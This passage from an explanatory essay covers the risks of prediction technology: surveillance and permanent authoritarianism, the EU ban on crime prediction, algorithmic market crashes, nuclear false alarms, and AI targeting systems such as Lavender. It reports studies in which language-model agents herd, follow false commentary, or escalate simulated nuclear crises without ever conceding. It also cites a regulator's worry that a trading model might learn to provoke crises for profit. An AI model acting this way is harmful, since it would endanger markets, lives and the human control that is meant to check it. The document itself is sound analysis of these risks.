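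Surveillance can also discourage people before the police do anything. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop, across 11 countries, in Google searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. These studies show that people change what they read even in a democracy where reading it is legal, though not that anyone gave up political activity. The effect is presumably stronger where such reading leads to arrest.

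### Could it make authoritarian rule permanent?

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could last extremely long, and guessed that there was a 5% chance of one emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. The version of the argument that concerns prediction has three premises:

1. Prediction lets rulers find opponents before they can organise.
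2. Machines replace most of the police and soldiers who might refuse orders.
3. No outside rival can defeat the regime or show its people a better life.

The Chinese protest study partly supports early detection, but reducing weather-driven unrest by a quarter still leaves three quarters of it. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite one of the most extensive surveillance systems in the world. Police used phone data to trace participants afterwards, which is useful for repression but isn't early detection. Fear also makes the data less useful, because if everyone learns to browse, speak and shop like a loyal citizen, a model has less evidence of who is actually loyal.

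Insiders are a greater danger to most dictators than popular protest. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings about one in ten. To protect a dictator from insiders, surveillance would have to work on generals and ministers, who can find out how it operates and may control it. It might, since the Xinjiang app also scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks.

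The premise about human enforcers has little support so far. Beraja and colleagues did find that Chinese police hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. But *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties increased both public security spending and arrests of activists. In Xinjiang, the government sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, or about one for every 65 Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. That is close to the ratio in East Germany, where the secret police had roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people. One Xinjiang official described colleagues whose eyes were red from trying to keep up with the platform's demands.

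AI systems that can read files and write reports could take over much of the work of surveillance, so Xinjiang in 2018 is a poor guide to how many people a regime will need in 2040. Replacing the people who make arrests is harder, because it would take robots or a population so frightened that few arrests are necessary.

The absence of outside rivals is the premise least likely to hold soon, because the world has several great powers. Exports of surveillance technology might help many autocracies survive, but those autocracies could still fight each other or collapse from within. Caplan's scenario depends on a world government to remove the rivals, which would be a far larger change than any technological change described here.

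To be close to permanent, a regime would also need a very low risk of collapse each year. If that risk is a constant p, the regime lasts 1/p years on average and survives n years with probability (1 − p)^n. If surveillance cuts p from 4% to 1%, the average regime lasts 100 years instead of 25, which would be terrible for several generations, but its chance of surviving 500 years is only about 0.7%. For an even chance of surviving 1,000 years, p would have to be about 0.07%. The evidence supports some reduction in p, but nothing observed so far suggests one that large.

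### Surveillance as protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known argument that extreme surveillance might prevent a catastrophe. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, he compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most are useful or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default devastate the civilisation that drew it. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his example of a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and someone among billions of people would do so.

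The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, such devastation is almost certain unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and at global governance. Policing would deal with individuals who want to cause mass destruction, and governance with states that have reasons to race or attack. Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general ability to prevent such disasters would require. Nautilus presents the hypothesis more strongly, as a claim that universal surveillance is the only defence.

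Would-be mass murderers are so rare that nearly everyone the system flagged would be innocent, which is a practical objection to using it. But if one missed person could destroy a city, a government might accept a great many false alarms, provided that the people flagged were quickly checked rather than sent to a detention camp.

Monitoring dangerous materials is usually better than monitoring everyone. Governments can track enriched uranium, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for sequences from dangerous viruses. This approach works for any technology that needs a rare ingredient. It wouldn't work for Bostrom's hypothetical bomb, because nobody can control glass, metal and batteries, but nobody knows whether a weapon that easy to make is possible.

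The most serious objection is that the cure could be an existential risk itself. A global authority that could watch everyone would have early detection and no outside rival, which are two of the three premises above. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny. Let v be the chance that a black ball destroys civilisation, r the share of that risk that surveillance would remove, and t the chance that it would lead to permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance is worth having only when

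r × v > t

If v is 10% and r is one half, t would have to be below 5%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these numbers. But governments can already reduce v by controlling materials, which leaves less for mass surveillance to prevent. The records from Xinjiang and Pasco County are reasons not to assume that t is small.

### The EU ban on predicting individual crimes

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. A system that rated a man as a likely burglar based only on his age, address and debts would be illegal.

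The exceptions are wide:

- Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.
- The ban generally doesn't cover predictions about places, so a PredPol-style map would usually remain legal.
- Systems used only for national security fall outside the Act altogether.

The word "solely" in the ban could matter more than any of these. A police force might argue that its system is legal because an officer reviews each score, but the European Commission's guidelines accept human assessment only if it is meaningful. People often defer to automated recommendations, so a court may struggle to tell whether an officer meaningfully reviewed a score or just signed off on it. Systems that avoid the ban this way can still count as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed the duties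 that apply to high-risk systems.

National authorities enforce the ban, and since August 2025 they have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Where a state exempts them, a police force that used a banned system could be told to stop but not fined.

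## How automated predictions can set off a financial crash

A mistaken prediction can spread through financial markets in seconds, because programs trade on predictions, their trades move prices, and other programs use the new prices as information.

Automated trading is good for investors on most days. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that it lowered the cost of trading shares in large US companies. It becomes dangerous on the rare days when many programs sell at once and others stop buying.

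### How a fall in prices feeds on itself

Suppose 20 funds use similar models and own mostly the same shares. One morning, every model misclassifies the same news report, and the funds all sell some shares. Each fund still holds $500 million of shares, which it bought with $100 million of its own money and $400 million of loans. The sales lower prices by 2%, so each fund loses $10 million.

The funds' lenders let each fund hold at most $5 of shares for every $1 of its own money. A fund with $90 million of its own money left can hold only $450 million of shares, but it has $490 million, so it must sell $40 million. Together the funds must sell $800 million. If those sales lower prices by another 1%, the funds lose more money and must sell again. Each round is smaller than the last, and prices end up just under 4% lower.

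The size of the fall depends heavily on how many buyers remain. If half the usual buyers withdraw, so that $800 million of sales lowers prices by 2% instead of 1%, the total fall is about 10%. Models that treat falling prices as a sign of further falls will trigger more sales. Those sales lower prices again, which makes the predictions look correct, as with the newspaper forecast that caused a bank run. A fund whose managers realise that the news was harmless may still have to sell, because its loan limit depends only on the price.

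### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered their worst losses ever, although the US stock market ended the week slightly higher. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. They had built their models separately, but often from similar data and the same published research.

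*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggested that one or more large portfolios of this kind had to be closed quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more cash. Closing one means selling the "cheap" shares and buying back the "expensive" ones. Both steps move prices against every other fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then had to cut theirs.

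To estimate the damage, they simulated a simple version of the strategy, which lost about 6.9% between 7 and 9 August. A fund with $8 of positions for every $1 of capital would have lost about a quarter of its money in those three days. Goldman Sachs and other investors put $3 billion into one real fund that had lost about 30%.

Khandani and Lo later used transaction records to work out when the selling happened. They found a brief burst from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one from the opening of the market on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew their money. In the version of the paper published in 2011, a simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but made profits before and after it, which would have given these firms a good reason to withdraw.

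On Friday 10 August the simulated strategy regained 5.9%. The companies were worth about as much as on Monday, so prices recovered once the forced selling stopped. Funds that had closed their positions on Thursday missed the rebound.

Nobody has publicly confirmed who sold first or why. Khandani and Lo inferred their explanation from the behaviour of imitation portfolios. It fits the pattern of losses well, but it is still a hypothesis about a few firms that have kept their records private.

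### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because of the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m., Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). A sale this large, about $4.1 billion, would usually take five hours, but Posner writes in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* that this one took 20 minutes.

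The program was barely predictive. It used the previous minute's trading volume to estimate how much selling the market could absorb, which turned out to be a bad proxy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers.

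The E-Mini lost over 5% in less than five minutes. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes how arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, then spread the disruption to other markets. They bought the cheap contracts and sold the underlying shares. Many firms' programs automatically stopped trading because prices had moved so far. A few shares briefly sold for a cent because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its opening level.

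At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

The cause remains in dispute. The regulators' report gave Waddell & Reed's sale a central role, but the program sold more than half of its contracts after prices had started to recover, so the sale can't have been enough on its own. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that day that he never meant to complete, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud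 in 2016. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) think it very unlikely that his orders caused the crash. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, was probably right when he said in 2010 that there was "no one culprit".

### A formula for the amplification

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a preprint, try to calculate how much AI could amplify such falls. They combine three ideas: predictions that change what they predict, AI systems that make the same mistakes, and people who lose the skill to judge for themselves. Their central formula is

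r = φρβ / λ′

where r measures how much of one round of losses carries over into the next.

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of investment institutions that use AI | 0.70 |
| ρ | Correlation between the AI systems' signals | 0.60 |
| β | Share of a pricing error that carries over into the asset's real value | 0.28 |
| λ′ | How far a given amount of trading moves the price | None in the main text |

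The least familiar of these, β, measures how much a company's real value falls when its shares are underpriced. Suppose the shares fall $10 below what they are worth. Lenders may take the low price as a bad sign and charge the company more interest, which makes it worth less. If β is 0.28, its real value falls by $2.80 a share. AI systems retrained on the new prices may then make more pessimistic predictions, repeating the cycle.

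If the first loss is 1, the next rounds add r, r² and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Meng and Chen estimate that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which puts the multiplier between 1.18 (1/0.85) and 1.54 (1/0.65). Tail losses, the average losses in the worst cases, would be 18% to 54% larger than without AI. The model also predicts that markets will be calmer than before on ordinary days, so a regulator who watched only everyday price movements would underestimate the danger.

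Skill loss makes the move to AI hard to reverse. In the model, fund managers follow AI partly because a manager who goes against the crowd and loses money may be fired. Once this pressure passes a tipping point, nearly everyone adopts AI, and managers' own judgement gets worse with disuse. If a manager gives AI half the weight in decisions and the rate of skill loss is 0.02, the variance of the manager's own errors grows by 1% per period and doubles after about 70 periods. Easing the pressure to where it was before the tipping point is then not enough to reverse the move, because managers' own judgement has become a worse alternative to AI. In one of Meng and Chen's simulations, the move to AI took about 8 years and the return took more than 15.

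That result depends on a real and lasting loss of skill, and the evidence from pilots and doctors on whether this happens is mixed. Meng and Chen acknowledge that managers may only be delegating work they could take up again.

### Whether the formula holds up

Meng and Chen's claim that AI reduces market depth contradicts their own definitions. Market depth, the inverse of price impact, is the amount of trading it takes to move the price by a given amount. Their table of symbols defines λ as inverse depth, and their equation makes λ fall as more institutions adopt AI, so depth must grow. Elsewhere they call λ itself "market depth" and conclude that AI reduces depth.

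Even with the label corrected, the formula would make crashes worse when each trade moves the price less, because λ′ is the denominator. The opposite happened in the example with 20 funds. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading, on which Meng and Chen's builds, traders place larger orders when each order moves the price less, and these two effects cancel exactly. To defend the formula on these grounds, they would have to show why the larger orders matter more. AI adoption would probably have little effect on λ anyway. If the AI systems' shared error varies as much as the asset's value does, Meng and Chen's equation implies that 70% adoption lowers λ by only about 8%.

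The range of 18% to 54% also depends on λ′, whose value the main text doesn't provide. Multiplying the estimates of φ, ρ and β gives about 0.118, so r is between 0.15 and 0.35 only if λ′ is between about 0.34 and 0.78. Tail losses would rise by 13% if λ′ were 1, and by 6% if it were 2.

The other estimates are indirect. Meng and Chen estimated ρ by comparing how much returns vary among institutions that use AI with how much they vary among those that don't. They estimated β from how slowly gaps between prices and fundamentals close, but admit that this could also reflect investors learning gradually. They took φ from a trend towards more similar portfolios. In quarterly filings by large US investment managers, the average similarity of two portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale where 1 means identical. The growth of index funds and of a few giant technology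 companies could also have caused this rise. Meng and Chen try to control for both, but describe their causal evidence as only suggestive.

The two best-known episodes don't fit the model well either. If β is zero, r is zero and the model has no amplification, however similar the AI systems are. But prices recovered within days in 2007 and within minutes in 2010 because the companies' real value had hardly changed. Forced selling and a lack of buyers drove prices down, and the formula includes neither. The model may better fit a slower crisis, in which low share prices gradually make it harder for companies to borrow.

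### Markets made of AI traders

Researchers can't safely start a crash to see what AI traders would do, so they build small artificial markets. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how similar the rest were. More capable models behaved more alike, whether or not the same company had made them. Adding more models could not remove the part they shared, just as adding more analysts can't remove errors they have in common. The remaining variance was about half that of a single model.

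The comparison used 21 pairs from only seven models, so the link with capability could easily change with different models. If the link holds, requiring funds to buy AI from different suppliers would help less than one might expect.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were language models that received an estimate of the true value, and the others bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

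The result reversed when every model also received false commentary each round, saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling the models to trade on a lower one. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

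This shows that shared misinformation can turn useful traders into harmful ones. It is weaker evidence that better models make markets riskier. All the models received the same false instructions, so they would probably have made similar mistakes even if they had little else in common. A real fund could also check the claim against other sources.

*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared language models with simpler AI that learns by trial and error. Thirty AI investors in a fund of 50 each chose whether to withdraw their $1 or stay. The fund had to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out $1, so each withdrawal left less for those who stayed. A number θ from 0 to 1 measured the strength of the fund's investments, and staying paid up to 2θ dollars. Everyone should leave if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. In between,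 each investor should do what the others do, as in a bank run.

When θ was known and the fund could not default, the trial-and-error learners all left the fund if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. The language models, all copies of DeepSeek's R1, made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some of them left. When each received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of its exact value, they coordinated almost exactly as economic theory recommends.

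The learners became much more dangerous when staying paid 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody leaves, and leaving pays 1. But each payoff of zero cuts a learner's estimate of the payoff from staying by 10%, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to about 0.94. The learner then leaves and rarely tries staying again, so it rarely discovers its mistake, just as a bank never sees how the applicants it refused would have repaid. Such learners withdrew too often even from strong funds. The language models calculated the average payoff and barely changed their behaviour.

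Anand and colleagues conclude that financial stability depends heavily on which type of AI investors use, and the contrast supports that conclusion. But the language models' instructions included the exact payoff formula, which investors in a real crisis don't know, and some models identified the problem as a textbook one.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) found that language models did worse in longer games. In one, 15 agents acting as depositors decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank that would survive if they stayed. Across seven models, 77% of the banks failed. In another game, lenders chose whether to extend a borrower's debts, and 83% of the borrowers defaulted. When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised to stay, bank failures fell to 26%. Such promises worked best when many agents made them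 early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank.

The simulation's design may exaggerate the 77% failure rate. In each round, depositors stated a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to decide at random whether they withdrew. A depositor who gave a probability of only 10% in every round would have a 72% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds. Fu and colleagues also chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail. The comparison between games with and without coalitions is therefore more informative than the failure rate.

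### What the regulators conclude

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected AI to make markets more efficient but warned that firms could herd into similar positions and amplify a shock. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn to make crises more likely because they are profitable.

Such a model would need considerable freedom to act without people, and few have it so far. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) reports that 75% of UK financial firms use some form of AI. But in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of firms' uses of AI made decisions entirely without people. Reliance on a few suppliers is further advanced. The three largest provide 44% of the AI models that UK financial firms buy from outside, up from 18% in 2022.

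The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed four main vulnerabilities in 2024: dependence on outside suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. It thought existing rules already covered many of these but that regulators lacked the information to monitor how firms use AI. Researchers lack this information too. For instance, *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) argues that US banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled", but it measures AI use by counting the banks that mention AI in their filings, and it infers the coupling from banks' profits, which can move together even when their models make different decisions.

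US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in February 2025 that widespread use of generative AI could lead to herding and make markets more volatile. Research by Fed staff is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had, though they could herd when told to maximise profit.

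### Early warnings and trading halts

AI may also help regulators notice trouble earlier. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* describes how ECB researchers used language models to analyse the bank's stability reviews from 2004 to 2025. GPT-based models identified explicit warnings better than other methods and gave stronger signals during the 2008 crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. These results could overstate how well the models would detect a new crisis, because their training data may include later texts describing how the 2008 crisis turned out. The ECB has also introduced an indicator called SPOT, which uses language models and financial news to estimate the likelihood and severity of possible crisis triggers.

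Financial crises are rare, so even a good indicator will probably give many false alarms. A regulator may also hesitate to publish an accurate warning, because saying that a bank is weak can start a run on it.

Trading halts work whether or not anyone predicted the crash. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the flash crash didn't reach. Separate limits now apply to individual shares. A halt gives people time to find out whether there is real bad news, and gives buyers time to return.

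Trading halts can also cause the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who expected a closure had a reason to sell before it came. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Limiting trading speed may also destabilize markets. It did so in Meng and Chen's simulations, while a cap on how far institutions could rely on AI reduced volatility by 26%.

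A halt also doesn't remove the need to sell, because the 20 funds in the example would still exceed their loan limits when trading resumed. Stricter limits on borrowing would help more. If each fund with $100 million of its own money could hold only $300 million of shares, the first 2% fall would force it to sell $12 million instead of $40 million, and prices would end up about 2.3% lower instead of almost 4%. The funds would also earn less in good years, so they have little reason to accept such a limit unless their rivals must too.

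## How predictions in military warning and targeting could escalate a war

A stock exchange can stop trading for 15 minutes while people check whether bad news is true, but leaders warned of incoming nuclear missiles may have less time than that. Waiting may cause them to lose the weapons and command posts they would need to respond if the attack is real, while acting on a false alarm would mean starting the war themselves.

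### From a sensor to a decision

Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars pick up the missiles later in their flight. Duty officers and their computers use these signals to estimate whether an attack is under way and how large it is. Senior commanders then confer and recommend a response, and a political leader decides.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was mostly declassified in 2015, describes how little time Soviet leaders had to respond to a missile attack in the early 1980s. Soviet satellites and radars gave about 30 minutes' warning of land-based US missiles and a little over 15 minutes' warning of submarine missiles aimed at Moscow. Once officers had confirmed an attack, Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to decide how to respond. They feared that the Pershing II, a new US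 missile in West Germany, would cut the total warning to about 8 minutes, although its range was too short to reach Moscow.

Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm is false, just as a test for rare offenders flags mostly innocent people. Suppose the chance of an attack today is one in a million, and the warning system would certainly detect one but also gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is then real. If a second, independent type of sensor with a 1% false alarm rate also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 9%. But if leaders already believed there was a 1% chance of an attack today, a single alarm from the first system would look about 91% likely to be real. A political forecast that makes leaders expect war can therefore make a false alarm far more dangerous, even if the sensors are just as reliable.

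Leaders also have more reason to act quickly if their weapons are easy to destroy. The board estimated that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. Most Soviet submarines were in port, and no long-range bombers stood ready. A country that could still retaliate after an attack can wait to see whether the missiles are real.

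### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. US missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. A technician had put a training tape into a live computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Radar sites detected no attack, and the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles either.

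On 3 June 1980, screens at US command posts showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200. The odd numbers made operators suspicious, according to The Black Vault. UPI (2019) attributes that year's false alarms to a failed computer chip and "faulty message design". NORAD constantly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Three days later, the computers produced almost the same false data, and some bomber crews started their engines. According to a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers contained this alarm before it led to a threat assessment conference, the call that brings in senior commanders.

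One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The defence secretary later told Carter to expect more false alerts but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

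On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that was about a year old reported that the US had launched several missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to start with so few missiles. The General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement immediately.

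In all four cases, people compared the warning with other sensors or with what they thought an attack would look like. Low tension also helped in 1979, because it led officers to doubt the warning from the start. A machine-learning system would have had no real nuclear attack in its training data, and it might have assigned the same high probability of attack to a cloud as to a real missile launch.

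### A computer model of the danger of war

From the late 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to predict a US nuclear attack with a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The board, which calls the programme VRYAN, reports that the KGB began using a computer model in 1979. The model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength, reportedly chosen because the Soviets thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and natural resources.

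The model set the overall power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts considered a score of 60 safe and 70 comfortable. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review includes a claim that the Soviet Union would then strike first within a few weeks. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the ruling committee, had made such a plan, or that anyone had connected the model to military operations.

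The score compared the two countries' strength, and the KGB used it as a proxy for US intentions. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained a decisive advantage. They couldn't test this assumption because the United States had never attacked the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. The closest precedent was evidence against it, since the United States did not attack from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The model may still have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

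The other half of RYaN was a list of warning signs. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made signs of a US attack its top intelligence priority, and over the next two years its officers abroad received increasingly detailed instructions. The signs they had to look for included:

- unusually full car parks at government buildings, and changes in when secretaries arrived for work
- officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls
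- large blood drives, and checks on fallout shelters
- movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings
- museums closing to move their collections to safety
- the mass slaughter of livestock

From February 1983, posts in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed an attack was close. Yet the London office sent alarming reports on Western military preparations, partly to satisfy Moscow's demands.

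If 20 posts each sent one worrying item every two weeks, Moscow would receive 520 a year. How much these should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the posts were to send them in each case:

odds after a report = odds before × P(report | attack planned) / P(report | no attack planned)

If the posts always find something to report, both probabilities are close to 1, and the reports should not change officials' estimates. But officials who treated each item as a warning would become more frightened and ask for more reports.

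### How close war came in November 1983

NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. In September its air force had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

Soviet forces reacted more strongly to the exercise than they had to earlier versions. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and the KGB told its posts to look for signs of an attack. The board had little doubt that the Soviets were worried but found it hard to judge how much. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put the relationship "on a hair trigger". US officers noticed some of the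 Soviet activity and chose not to raise their own alert level. The board thought this was the right decision, but that the officers had made it on instinct because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

A CIA study (1997) also concluded that the Soviet fears were probably genuine. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2021) argues that newly released US documents show the two countries came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

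The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), disagrees. He uses archives from former Soviet allies, whereas most accounts of a near-disaster rely on Western documents and on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. According to Miles, RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had yet to be made. The KGB and its allies didn't settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The head of East German foreign intelligence considered RYaN a waste of time.

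Miles also notes that the Politburo spent its first meeting after the exercise on domestic matters. An East German spy inside NATO reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers who monitored NATO's nuclear communications believed they would recognise a real order to fire. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes, which suggests that the Soviets did not think the strikes might be real. The US review gives a slightly later date for the end of the alert.

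Miles has the stronger evidence on whether Soviet leaders considered striking first. Former officials may have played down their fears, and the KGB's archives remain closed, but a decision to prepare for war would probably have left more evidence. RYaN could still have been dangerous. Its computer system was unfinished, but officers abroad were already sending alarming reports that they didn't believe. Those reports could have mattered more if the satellite alarm had come during the exercise, or if Petrov had expected an attack.

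### Predicting whom to attack

Armed forces now use predictive systems to choose targets as well as to warn of attacks. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing phones or addresses, raised a person's score. Early in the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

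According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been listed by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Because people tend to follow automated recommendations, such a short check would probably catch few errors.

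The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. No outside body has published an audit that could settle the dispute. Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would mean little without knowing how the army defined a militant. Lowering the score required for the list would also have added more doubtful cases.

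US forces have used Maven, a system that finds possible targets in images and other data, to help select targets in Iraq and Syria. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A US official said that people checked each step that involved AI.

Striking the wrong target could escalate a war between nuclear powers if the target were connected to nuclear forces. James Acton points out in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some satellites, radars and command posts serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. An army might destroy a radar because software classified it as part of an air defence network. If the radar was also used to detect nuclear missiles, the other side could see the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack.

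### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies in 2024 tested how language models behave when they play national leaders, though those models are now well out of date. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models played much the same way even when told that the players were pacifists or violent sociopaths.

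In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models, including GPT-5.2, played opposing leaders in nuclear crises, choosing from a scale of actions that went up to all-out nuclear war. Every model threatened to use nuclear weapons, but the models were less likely to use them than to threaten to. All-out war was rare, and willingness to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield varied greatly between models.

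The simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to represent accidents in war. In two cases GPT-5.2 chose actions at 950 and 725, and random escalation pushed both to 1,000, the level of all-out war. A leader who tries to stop just short of all-out war may therefore cause it by accident. The models never made even a symbolic concession when losing, although they sometimes became less aggressive. The study suggests that training may have made it easier for them to escalate than to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

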